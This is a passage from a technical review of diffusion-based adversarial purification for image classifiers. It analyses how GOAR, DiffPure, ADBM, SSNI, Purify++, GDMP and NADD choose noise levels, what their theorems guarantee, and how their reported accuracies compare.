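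$$\sigma_v=\frac{\|v\|\,s}{0.5\,\sqrt{c\cdot 32\cdot 32}}.$$

In the classifier's normalised inputs, each colour channel has been divided by its standard deviation. Multiplying by $s$, the average of these standard deviations, converts the length back to the scale from 0 to 1. The diffusion model uses a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so the formula divides by 0.5. Dividing by the square root of the number of values in an image with $c$ channels gives the size per value.

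The code then finds which of the 1,000 timesteps has the $\sigma(t)$ closest to $\sigma_v$ and moves to the nearest timestep that the sampler, DDIM with 25 steps, visits. The code adds more noise, equivalent to 0.16 of the full range of timesteps, and the sampler denoises the image to $t=0$.

The printed listing is incomplete and uses two different names for the length of $v$. It also adds the extra noise by moving four places along the sampler's list of timesteps, which raises the timestep only if the list runs from low noise to high. The paper's text clearly states that the timestep goes up, so it takes precedence over the listing.

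Projecting all of CIFAR-10 took 3 to 4 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, or a few milliseconds per image. Park and colleagues still regard the computation required as a significant limitation.

### A perturbation of ordinary size

Take a CIFAR-10 perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.077 on the scale from 0 to 1, about the length that Liu and Wei's attacks produced. Its size per colour value is

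$$\frac{1.077}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.019,$$

or about five of the 255 brightness steps. On the diffusion model's scale this doubles to 0.039.

The standard linear schedule has $T=1{,}000$ timesteps, and $\beta_t = 1-\alpha_t$ rises in equal increments from 0.0001 to 0.02. At the start of the schedule, $\sigma(t)^2$ is almost exactly the sum of the $\beta$ values up to timestep $t$. This gives $\sigma(8)\approx0.037$ and $\sigma(9)\approx0.040$, so the matched timestep is 9. In GOAR's code, which numbers timesteps from zero, this would be timestep 8.

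A 25-step sampler is too coarse to use a timestep as low as 8. Its steps are 40 apart, so in the code's numbering it uses timesteps 0, 40, 80 and so on, with noise levels of 0.010, 0.144 and 0.275. Timestep 0, the nearest to 8, has about a quarter of the required noise level, and timestep 40 has 3.7 times the required level. Both are outside the factor of two that Permenter and Yuan estimated as the tolerance for CIFAR-10. In GOAR the rounding hardly matters, because the additional noise raises the level to about 0.56.

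A purifier that used only the matched noise level could run through every timestep from 9 down to 1 with just nine network evaluations. But these timesteps are all close to zero noise, where Min and colleagues found trained networks to be least accurate.

### Choosing a timestep without knowing the size

GOAR can base the timestep on $\|v\|$ because the benchmark sets that norm. A defender receives only the sum $x_0+\delta$ and has to choose the timestep in some other way.

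One option is to assume that the perturbation is as large as the attack limit allows. The table shows the matching rule applied to three limits that researchers use on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the colour values, so a limit of 12 lets an attacker change twelve values by the full range. In the last row, the rule is applied in reverse, starting from a timestep of 100, a common choice for purification.

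| Assumption | Longest perturbation (ℓ2) | Matching noise level | Matched timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 limit of 1 | 1.00 | 0.036 | 8 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.063 | 16 |
| ℓ1 limit of 12 | 3.46 | 0.125 | 35 |
| Timestep fixed at 100 | 9.4 | 0.34 | 100 |

For the perturbation of length 1.077, the ℓ∞ row gives a noise level 1.6 times too high, which is still within the factor of two. The drawback is that the defender has to guess both the norm and the size, and a real attacker need not keep to either.

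Most purifiers instead use one fixed timestep for every image, chosen by trial. DiffPure uses timestep 100 on CIFAR-10, which would match a perturbation more than five times as long as any within the 8/255 bound. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too much noise can remove the content of the image, while too little cannot remove the perturbation. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the effect of too much noise with one-dimensional data clustered around 1 and −1, where a noisy point that started near 1 ends up near −1 after denoising. The purified point is realistic but may belong to the wrong class. In *LoRID* (2024), images purified from timestep 200 keep their meaning, but those purified from timestep 500 differ from the originals because so much noise leaves too little information to recover them.

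*ADBM* (Li, Sun et al., 2024) measured this trade-off for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using a five-step deterministic sampler and an adaptive attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Timestep | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 92.4% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 42.2% | 43.8% | 44.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 49.0% |

Robust accuracy is still rising at timestep 150, where the noise level is about eight times the level that matches the longest perturbation within the limit. The series starts too high to show how a purifier would perform at the matching timestep, 16. But if purification only had to remove noise of the perturbation's size, there would be no reason for robust accuracy to keep improving so far above the matching level.

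### Estimating the size from the image

Using a single timestep adds the same amount of noise to clean and attacked images. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) shows a CIFAR-10 dog that a classifier labels "frog" after DiffPure at timestep 100 but "dog" after DiffPure at timestep 60. For another image, timestep 100 was too low to remove the perturbation. The paper's method, SSNI, therefore chooses a timestep for each image.

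SSNI uses the length of the score, the gradient that points towards more likely images. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, this length grew steadily as the perturbation limit rose from 0 to 8/255. The score network itself needs a noise level as input, which leads to a circular problem, because the right level is what the method is supposed to find. SSNI avoids this by averaging the scores of noisy copies of the image at timesteps up to 20. If $r(x)$ is the length of this average, the main version of the method sets the timestep to

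$$t(x)=\frac{t^*+b}{1+\exp\bigl(-(r(x)-\mu)/\tau\bigr)}.$$

Here $t^*$ is the usual fixed timestep, $\mu$ is the average of $r$ over 5,000 clean images, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the timestep changes with $r$. The constant $b$ allows the timestep to exceed $t^*$ for heavily perturbed images.

This formula adapts the noise but doesn't match it to the size of the perturbation. For a typical clean image, with $r(x)=\mu$, it gives a timestep of $(t^*+b)/2$. With $t^*=100$ and $b=0$, that is timestep 50, where the noise level is about 0.17, nearly three times the level that matches the longest perturbation within 8/255.

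Sun and colleagues added SSNI to DiffPure, GDMP and GNS. GDMP is a variant of DiffPure that steers the output toward the input, and GNS purifies in several rounds with a gradual noise schedule. The attacks accounted for how SSNI chooses the timestep, and their perturbations were limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with a fixed timestep, then with SSNI.

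| Dataset | Purifier | Clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 89.7% → 93.3% | 48.0% → 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | GDMP | 92.5% → 94.1% | 36.7% → 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GNS | 90.1% → 93.6% | 56.1% → 56.5% |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 68.2% → 70.3% | 30.3% → 33.7% |
| ImageNet | GDMP | 74.2% → 75.1% | 0.4% → 5.2% |
| ImageNet | GNS | 70.2% → 72.7% | 42.5% → 43.5% |

Clean accuracy improves in every row. Robust accuracy improves too, but for DiffPure and GNS on CIFAR-10 the gain is about as large as the variation between runs. In those cases, the benefit is less noise on clean images with no loss of robustness, which a lower fixed timestep would probably not achieve. The robust accuracies may be too high because the attack computed its gradients through a simplified version of the purifier.

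The estimate must be fairly stable to be useful. When Sun and colleagues used the score at a single noise level instead of the average, clean accuracy still rose but robust accuracy fell. SSNI also adds about half a second per image to DiffPure's 3.9 seconds on CIFAR-10, and more than five seconds to its 9.0 seconds on ImageNet.

Research on blind denoising (denoising without knowing the noise level) suggests that we can estimate the size of a perturbation directly, at least for random noise. According to *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026), classical methods estimate the noise level from patches with little texture, and when the data is low-dimensional, a single noisy image can be enough to recover the level. In high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies at a given noise level, so we can infer the level from an image's distance to the manifold.

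*Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) compares two networks that differ only in whether they receive the noise level as an input. They denoise equally well, so the blind network must get the information it needs from the image. The paper also suggests that a preset schedule can harm an ordinary diffusion model when the noise level that best fits the image drifts from the scheduled level. If the scheduled level is too low, some noise remains, and if it is too high, the image becomes blurry.

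Abuduweili and colleagues correct this drift during image generation, and their method shows how one might train an estimator for purification. Their network takes the noisy image and the scheduled level $\sigma_t$ and predicts a relative correction $\hat r_t$, giving a corrected level of $\sigma_t(1+\hat r_t)$. The true distance to the manifold is unknown, so they train the network on the distance between a clean image and its noisy copy. The network reuses the first half of the denoiser to save computation.

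In an ideal flat geometry, these estimates would also work for adversarial perturbations, because they depend only on the image's distance from the manifold. But real estimators are trained on random noise, and an attacker can exploit the ways an adversarial perturbation differs from it. For example, if an estimator relies on smooth patches, the attacker could leave those patches untouched and hide the perturbation in textured areas. The defender would then choose too low a timestep.

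### Equal size does not make a perturbation Gaussian

Even if a defender knew $\|\delta\|$ exactly, the denoiser's input would still differ from those it was trained on, because it was trained to remove only random noise.

The usual approach is to add enough Gaussian noise to make the attacked and clean images look alike. Li and colleagues argue that too much of the difference remains at practical timesteps. A calculation supports this for individual images. Adding noise turns the clean image into a Gaussian distribution centred on $x_0$, and the attacked image into one of the same width centred on $x_0+\delta$. On the diffusion model's scale, the perturbation from the example has a length of 2.15, and the noise level at timestep 100 is 0.34, so the centres are 6.4 standard deviations apart. An observer who knew both centres could tell which distribution a noisy image came from with an error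 rate below one in a thousand. The centres would be only one standard deviation apart at a timestep of about 410, but by then the noise has destroyed much of the image.

Purification can still work without this overlap, because projection removes the off-manifold component of $\delta$ wherever the noisy image lies. But this requires the network to denoise attacked images correctly, and ordinary training includes none.

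ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model) adds them. Li and colleagues fine-tune an existing diffusion model to lead from noisy attacked images back to clean ones. If purification starts at timestep $t^*$, the training input at an earlier timestep $t$ is, in rescaled coordinates,

$$y_t=x_0+\sigma(t)\,\epsilon+\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{\sigma(t^*)^2}\,\delta .$$

At $t^*$ the input contains the whole perturbation. When the noise level has fallen by half, a quarter of the perturbation is left, and at zero noise none remains. Li and colleagues derived this rate so that the denoising steps do not require knowledge of $\delta$, which the defender does not have. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise together with a scaled copy of the perturbation, by minimising

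$$\mathbb E\left\|\epsilon+\frac{\sigma(t)}{\sigma(t^*)^2}\,\delta-\epsilon_\theta\right\|^2 .$$

If the prediction is perfect, subtracting $\sigma(t)\,\epsilon_\theta$ from $y_t$ leaves exactly $x_0$.

The training perturbations come from a three-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack is designed to make a fixed classifier mislabel the purified image, so it targets the purifier and the classifier together. Fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training. ADBM then purifies images the same way as DiffPure, but with different weights.

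The table compares the two on CIFAR-10 at timestep 100. The attack was PGD with 200 steps, and it averaged each gradient over 20 random draws of the purifier's noise.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Clean images | ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | ℓ1 limit of 12 | ℓ2 limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 5 | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| DiffPure | 1 | 92.3% | 43.0% | 45.2% | 59.6% |
| ADBM | 5 | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
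| ADBM | 1 | 91.5% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 61.9% |

With five steps, ADBM's robust accuracy averages 53.5% over the three attacks, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure. The results vary by about two percentage points between runs, but ADBM has the higher robust accuracy in every column. Its advantage extends to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, although it was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations.

DiffPure can match ADBM's robustness by adding more noise. In the earlier series, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 47.9% at timestep 130, but its clean accuracy was 89.8%, compared with ADBM's 91.9%. At the same robustness, the fine-tuning therefore raises clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

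ADBM's robustness depends heavily on how Li and colleagues generate the training perturbations. When they left the classifier out of the attack, average robust accuracy fell to 50.1%, only a point above DiffPure. It fell to 50.2% when the timestep or the noise changed while they were computing a perturbation. Training on adversarial images therefore helps mainly when the images still fool the classifier after purification. This makes ADBM similar to adversarial training, applied to the purifier instead of the classifier. It also goes beyond projection, because it trains the purifier to recover the original image rather than the nearest point on the manifold. If attacks tend to move images along the manifold in predictable ways, ADBM can learn to reverse some of that movement too.

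Li and colleagues also prove that ADBM would restore the clean image in one step if its training loss were zero. But the loss cannot reach zero, because no network can identify the part of the noise that lies along the manifold. With $d=30$, this part alone contributes about 30 to the loss. At timestep 100, the theorem bounds the squared error by 11.5 times the loss, so the bound on the distance from the clean image is at least about 19. The perturbation has a length of only 2.15, so this bound is too weak to support ADBM, and the support comes from the experiments.

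Other purifiers rely on other differences between perturbations and Gaussian noise. *MANI-Pure* (2025) criticises adding the same amount of noise everywhere, because perturbations are not spread evenly over coarse and fine detail. It calls earlier adaptive methods, including SSNI, "largely fixed or heuristic", and adds more noise where it expects the image to be most vulnerable.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) purifies images with a network that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. It does not estimate the noise or adapt a timestep. Small perturbations make the network rely on the wrong patches, which increases the reconstruction error, so the purifier changes the input step by step to reduce this error. Each step changes every colour value by a fixed amount, and the total change has a fixed limit. The defender still has to choose this limit,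 and a clean image can change as much as an attacked one.

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, AMRM-Pure reached a robust accuracy of 50.6% with MaskDiT, a diffusion model that works on patches, and 62.1% after fine-tuning with a classification loss. Dou and colleagues list ADBM at 47.7%, but with a larger classifier. Their own method reached only 40.5% with a plain masked autoencoder, so much of its success depends on the generative model. The attack may also have been weaker than it appears, because each purification step uses only the sign of a gradient, and the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Even exact gradients through these steps therefore omit how the purifier's correction changes with the image.

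## Adding noise before denoising

Starting the deterministic sampler at the matched timestep removes too little of a perturbation. In the Gaussian model, the sampler keeps a fraction $\sqrt{\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)}$ of any deviation along a direction in which images have variance $\lambda$. The CIFAR-10 perturbation has a matched noise level of $\sigma = 0.039$, so $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0015. Along directions where $\lambda$ equals $\sigma^2$, 71% of the perturbation survives, and more survives where $\lambda$ is larger. A purifier can remove more by first adding Gaussian noise and then denoising from a higher timestep.

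### How much noise GOAR adds

Park and colleagues raise the matched timestep by $0.16T$, which is 160 of the 1,000 timesteps, or four steps of their 25-step sampler. Variances of independent noise add, so the noise that takes an image from timestep $t_1$ to $t_2$ has, in rescaled coordinates, a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma(t_2)^2-\sigma(t_1)^2}.$$

In the example, the timestep rises from 9 to 169 and the noise level from 0.039 to 0.59. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.589, so the perturbation contributes only about 0.4% of the total variance. After rounding to the sampler's coarse steps, the noise level is 0.56.

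The added noise is about fifteen times as large as the perturbation, although Park and colleagues describe it as small. Because of this noise, matching the timestep to the perturbation has little effect on the total noise level. A perturbation ten times as large would have a matched timestep of about 115 and a total noise level of about 1.1, less than twice the level for the original perturbation. The constant 0.16 therefore sets the strength of the purification, and Park and colleagues report no comparison with other values.

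Their code also fixes the random seed, so the same image receives the same noise on every run. This makes a benchmark reproducible, but the purifier would be deterministic to an attacker who knew the seed.

### What the extra noise removes

The table applies the sampler's shrinkage factor to both noise levels. A factor of 0.25 means that denoising leaves a quarter of the deviation along a given direction. The variances are on the diffusion model's colour scale.

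| Variance of images along the direction | Kept at $\sigma=0.039$ | Kept at $\sigma=0.59$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The higher noise level removes far more of the perturbation in low-variance directions, but it also removes the same fraction of the image's own detail there. Purification is worthwhile if the attack depends on those directions more than correct classification does.

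A rough calculation suggests which rows matter for CIFAR-10. Its colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.5 on this scale, so the total variance is about 770. According to Melamed and colleagues' figures, 98 directions hold 90% of it and the next 118 hold another 5%. The average variance is about 7 in the first group, 0.3 in the second and 0.013 in the remaining 2,856 directions. At $\sigma=0.59$ the sampler keeps about 98%, 69% and 19% of a deviation in the three groups, respectively. At the matched level it keeps 95% even in the last group, where most of a random perturbation's length lies.

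This estimate, under which the matched timestep would remove almost nothing, is too pessimistic because it treats all images as samples from one Gaussian. A trained denoiser adapts to its input, so it can smooth a patch of sky while preserving an edge elsewhere. The variation around a particular image is much smaller than across the whole dataset, so a real denoiser can remove more than estimated at either noise level.

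Extra noise also makes the input look more like the network's training data. At $\sigma=0.59$, the Gaussian noise has a length of about 33, and the perturbation changes this length by less than 0.1, well within the random variation between draws. However, an observer who knew both the clean and the attacked image could still tell, about 97% of the time, which one the noise had been added to. The higher noise level also avoids the range near zero, where Min and colleagues found trained networks to be inaccurate.

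### DiffPure

DiffPure drops the match and adds a fixed amount of noise to every image. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that a perturbation is a small local structure, which the forward process smooths away before it destroys the content that determines the label. Their time variable runs from 0 to 1 rather than in 1,000 steps, so $t^*=0.1$ corresponds to timestep 100.

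The algorithm has two stages. The first runs the forward process on the incoming image, attacked or not, up to $t^*$. The second solves a stochastic differential equation backwards from $t^*$ to 0:

$$d\hat x=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\bigl[\hat x+2s_\theta(\hat x,t)\bigr]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w .$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The first term moves the image along the network's estimate of the score, towards more likely images, and the second adds fresh noise $d\bar w$. Nie and colleagues use a step size of 0.001, so $t^*=0.1$ takes 100 steps.

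The table shows the timesteps they chose for different attacks and the noise levels these imply. CelebA-HQ is a collection of face photographs, and the classifier there had to decide whether a person was wearing glasses. The last column is the noise level divided by the level that would match the longest perturbation the attacker may use.

| Dataset | Limit on the attack | $t^*$ | Noise level | Multiple of the matching level |
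|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.26 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 17 |
| CelebA-HQ | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 16 |
| CelebA-HQ | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 27 |

DiffPure adds more noise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker may change each colour value by only half as much. Image size is a likely reason. The ImageNet diffusion model works on 256 × 256 pixels, and shrinking such an image to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 averages 64 pixels into one. This reduces the noise from 0.52 to 0.065, so the coarse content remains clearly visible. Recognising glasses probably also requires less detail than telling many kinds of object apart. The best amount of noise therefore depends on the image and the task as well as the attack.

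### What DiffPure's theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 compares two populations of images. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after the forward process has run to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)$ measures how different two distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. Nie and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)}{\partial t}=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\int p_t(x)\,\bigl\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\bigr\|^2dx\le0 .$$

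The integral is the average squared difference between the two scores. As long as the scores differ somewhere that clean images with added noise occur, adding more noise brings the two distributions closer together.

The theorem gives no general rate, but for a single image the divergence between the noisy clean version and the noisy attacked one is

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma(t)^2}.$$

For the example perturbation, this quantity is about 1,536 at the matched noise level, 20 at DiffPure's $t^*=0.1$ and 6.6 at GOAR's total level. The divergence between the two populations is at most the average of this quantity over all images. Most of the gain therefore comes at noise levels well above the matched one.

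Even complete convergence would not guarantee correct labels. Suppose an attacker replaced every picture of a cat with a natural picture of a dog, and vice versa. If the two classes were equally common, the distribution of images would not change. The divergence would be zero at every timestep, but the purified images would still show the wrong animals. A limit on the size of the perturbation rules out this extreme case, but the theorem does not use one.

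The clean and adversarial distributions also converge because high noise erases all information about the original images, including their classes, and not just the attack. *NADD* likewise notes that the theorem does not guarantee that an image keeps its original class.

Theorem 3.2 does concern individual images. If the network's score never has a length above $C_s/2$, then with probability at least $1-p$ the purified image $\hat x$ satisfies

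$$\|\hat x-x_0\|\le\|\delta\|+\sigma(t^*)\sqrt{2n+4\sqrt{n\ln\tfrac1p}+4\ln\tfrac1p}+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s ,$$

where $\gamma(t^*)=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$. The last two terms grow with $t^*$. Nie and colleagues conclude that the timestep should be large enough for Theorem 3.1 to remove the perturbation and small enough for Theorem 3.2 to preserve the image.

The bound is too loose to show where that point lies. On CIFAR-10 with $t^*=0.1$ and $p=0.01$, the second term is about 28. The score at that timestep typically has a length of more than 160, so the third term adds at least 18. Adding the perturbation's length of 2.15 brings the bound to about 48. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are typically about 39 apart, so a purifier could return a picture of something else without violating the bound.

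The bound is also smallest at $t^*=0$, where it equals $\|\delta\|$ because the purifier does nothing. It therefore never shows that purification brings an attacked image closer to the clean one. This is because the proof adds the noise of the forward process to the fresh noise of the reverse process and counts the network's correction as a further source of error, even though this correction removes most of the noise.

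### The trade-off over timesteps

The theorems do not determine the best timestep, so Nie and colleagues looked for it by experiment. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell under all three attacks they tried. The best timestep was 0.15 against one of these attacks, StAdv, which shifts parts of an image slightly instead of changing colours directly.

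The text gives 0.075 as the best timestep for the ℓ∞ attack and 0.1 for the ℓ2 attack, but the main experiments use 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2. The values in the main experiments are probably right, because Nie and colleagues explain that the ℓ2 attack changes images least and so needs the least noise. To defend against all three attacks with a single timestep, they used 0.125.

On CIFAR-10, adding more noise by raising the timestep $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised robust accuracy against an attack with approximate gradients from 77.4% to 81.4%. On CelebA-HQ, raising $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 changed clean accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points and raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points, which is about the variation between runs.

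The noise level that gives the highest robust accuracy depends on how one attacks the purifier. Li and colleagues, who used a different sampler and attack, found that robust accuracy was still rising at timestep 150. DiffPure's headline robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 comes from tests with AutoAttack, which can be too weak against random defences, so the noise level at which DiffPure peaks may depend as much on that attack as on the purifier.

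### Noise during denoising

DiffPure adds noise at the start and again at every reverse step. To test whether the noise in the reverse steps matters, Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with the equivalent deterministic one, using the same network and $t^*=0.1$. Clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They suggest that the deterministic version is easier to attack because it contains much less randomness.

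The Gaussian model offers a second reason. To check their gradient code, Nie and colleagues derived how a change in the noisy image carries through the random sampler when the data are Gaussian. In rescaled coordinates, their formula becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2},$$

the square of the deterministic sampler's factor. At $t^*=0.1$, in a direction with variance 0.01, the random sampler keeps 8% of a perturbation and the deterministic one keeps 28%. One-step denoising has the same factor as the random sampler but produces blurry images. The random sampler avoids the blur because its fresh noise supplies new detail with the right variance. This detail is realistic, but it need not match what was in the original picture.

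Purifiers can also use an intermediate amount of randomness. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, multiply the fresh noise by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and adjust the score term so that the sampler still produces the right distribution. With $\rho=0$ the process is deterministic, and with $\rho=1$ it is DiffPure's. In the Gaussian model, the share of a perturbation that remains is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\right)^{(1+\rho^2)/2}.$$

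They varied $\rho$ on MNIST:

| $\rho$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.17% | 99.22% | 99.10% | 99.06% | 99.00% |
| Robust accuracy | 90.51% | 92.53% | 93.15% | 93.36% | 92.98% |

Some randomness clearly helps, but the difference in results between $\rho=0.75$ and $\rho=1$ is too small to conclude much from. The shrinkage formula alone implies that $\rho=1$ is best, so any real advantage of $\rho=0.75$ would have to come from something else, such as preserving the digit better.

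Zhang, Luo and Zhang also point out that if the forward and reverse processes are both deterministic, with no noise added, the reverse process exactly undoes the forward one and returns the attacked image unchanged. Even a high timestep does not purify the image unless the forward process adds noise that the reverse process does not simply undo.

The other main change in *Purify++* is to the forward process. DiffPure shrinks the image while adding noise, whereas *Purify++* only adds noise. The paper argues that shrinking makes different images indistinguishable too quickly, and proves that for a small gap $2h$ between two values, the time until the noisy versions overlap is of order $h^2$ with shrinking and of order $h$ without. However, its criterion for overlap is equivalent to $\sigma(t)\ge h/3$ in both cases. The theorem therefore compares how fast the two schedules reach the same ratio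 of noise to signal. At the same ratio, an exact denoiser would give the same result with either schedule.

A slower schedule can still be convenient because it gives the defender more usable timesteps to choose from. On MNIST, almost every timestep gave similar robustness without shrinking, and these results were better than the best results with shrinking. Part of this advantage could come from differences between the trained networks.

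The sampler's accuracy matters less for purification than for image generation. Zhang, Luo and Zhang compared a simple numerical method with a more accurate one on CIFAR-10. With 25 steps, the simple method generated much worse images (an FID of 22.4 against 3.7; FID measures image quality, and lower is better), but robust accuracy was almost the same (88.04% against 88.07%). They think this is because purification starts from a slightly noisy picture, which leads to smaller numerical errors than starting from pure noise. *Purify++* uses as few as 20 steps.

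*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) added Gaussian noise to attacked images before DiffPure did, then repeatedly moved the noisy images along the score. Nie and colleagues classify this as a variant of Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that does not pass through a sequence of falling noise levels. Their own Langevin purifier, which used only the score for clean images, reached a robust accuracy of 38.5%. They attribute the low figure to the network not having been trained on noisy or perturbed inputs at that setting. Their purifier left out the initial noise, so the result does not show how much that noise helped Yoon and colleagues' method.

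This Langevin purifier also included a term that pulled the output towards the attacked image. The weakest of the six strengths tested worked best, so staying close to the input did not help.

### Guidance from the attacked image

A purifier that adds enough noise to hide the perturbation may also hide the image's content. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced GDMP, which steers each reverse step towards the input image to preserve that content.

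But the input image contains the perturbation. *NADD* reports that GDMP can bring the output so close to the attacked image that the diffusion model reconstructs the perturbation along with the content. This is consistent with tests by Sun and colleagues, in which GDMP had near-zero robust accuracy on ImageNet.

MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise, so the attacked image influences the result only through guidance. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a guided method of this kind does not require the defender to choose a timestep. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) summarises the aim as imitating the path the diffusion model would take if the input were clean. MimicDiffusion bases its guidance on the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between colour values.

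The gradient of this distance for each colour value is only $+1$ or $-1$, depending on whether the value is above or below the target. As long as the generated value differs from the clean one by more than the perturbation, the attacked image gives the same sign as the clean image would. The perturbation can misdirect the guidance only once the generated image is very close to the clean one. As with GDMP, guidance that continues to the end can then restore the perturbation.

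### Stopping the guidance early

*NADD* (January 2026) combines much higher noise with guidance that stops before denoising ends. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise level goes up to 32, with the best results at 16, about 47 times DiffPure's usual level. An ordinary purifier could not recover the picture from that much noise. On an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the type of diffusion model that DiffPure uses lost details such as a bamboo stick once the noise level reached 4, and at 16 the panda was unrecognisable.

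NADD recovers the content with a "ring proximity correction". Before denoising, it creates a target

$$\bar x=x_a+r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $x_a$ is the input image, $v$ is a random Gaussian vector and $r$ is a random length between $\kappa_{\min}$ and $\kappa_{\max}$. The target thus lies in a ring-shaped region around the input, neither too close to it nor too far away. At each reverse step, NADD replaces the ordinary result $\hat x_{\text{ord}}$ with

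$$(1-w)\,\hat x_{\text{ord}}+w\,\bar x .$$

The weight $w$ falls as the noise level falls and is zero below a chosen cutoff, so the sampler runs without guidance from then on. NADD can also add fresh noise at each step, as DiffPure does.

The ring itself is unlikely to cancel a perturbation. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\delta$, so the target is about $\sqrt{\|\delta\|^2+r^2}$ from the clean image, farther than the attacked image was. The supporting theorem can guarantee a high probability that the image stays within the outer radius, but its lower bound on the probability that the image stays outside the inner radius is only $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi}N)$, where $N$ is the number of steps. For 38 steps, this is about 0.5%.

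The table shows *NADD*'s results for ImageNet under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The times are for one image on an Nvidia H100 graphics card.

| Purifier | Clean images | Robust accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.48% | 38.71% | 4.13 |
| GNS, eight runs | 70.74% | 42.15% | 46.98 |
| NADD | 76.23% | 44.23% | 1.08 |

*NADD* claims a record for robust accuracy, but its lead over GNS is about two percentage points. The test used 512 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone. The gains in clean accuracy and speed are larger. Based on these times, NADD is about 43 times as fast as GNS (the paper says 47), mainly because it needs a single run of 29 steps.

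The CIFAR-10 experiments indicate that removing perturbations depends on stopping the guidance early. When the guidance continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero, however much noise the forward process had added, because the diffusion model rebuilt the perturbation from the target. Stopping the guidance at a noise level between 0.4 and 0.6 greatly improved robust accuracy but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. For ℓ∞ attacks, *NADD* recommends stopping at 0.585, almost the same as the total noise level in the GOAR example. The initial noise level of 16 overstates the purifier's strength, since the guidance keeps restoring the attacked image until the noise has fallen to about 0.6.

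## Where the purified image lands and what makes it robust

Liu and Wei found that on CIFAR-10, purification more than doubles the distance between attacked images and their clean originals. The classifier still labels many more images correctly after purification, so the robustness must come from something other than restoring the originals.

### Distance to the clean image

The attacked images came from PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and purification started from timestep 100. The reverse-only purifier in the table is DDPM without the additional noise at the start. SSIM measures visual similarity and equals 1 for identical images. Distances are on the colour scale from 0 to 1.

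| Sampler | ℓ2 distance to the clean image | Largest change to a colour value | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 → 3.641 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 → 2.810 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

On ImageNet, the ℓ2 distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7. The purified images still show the same objects, since two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart on this scale.

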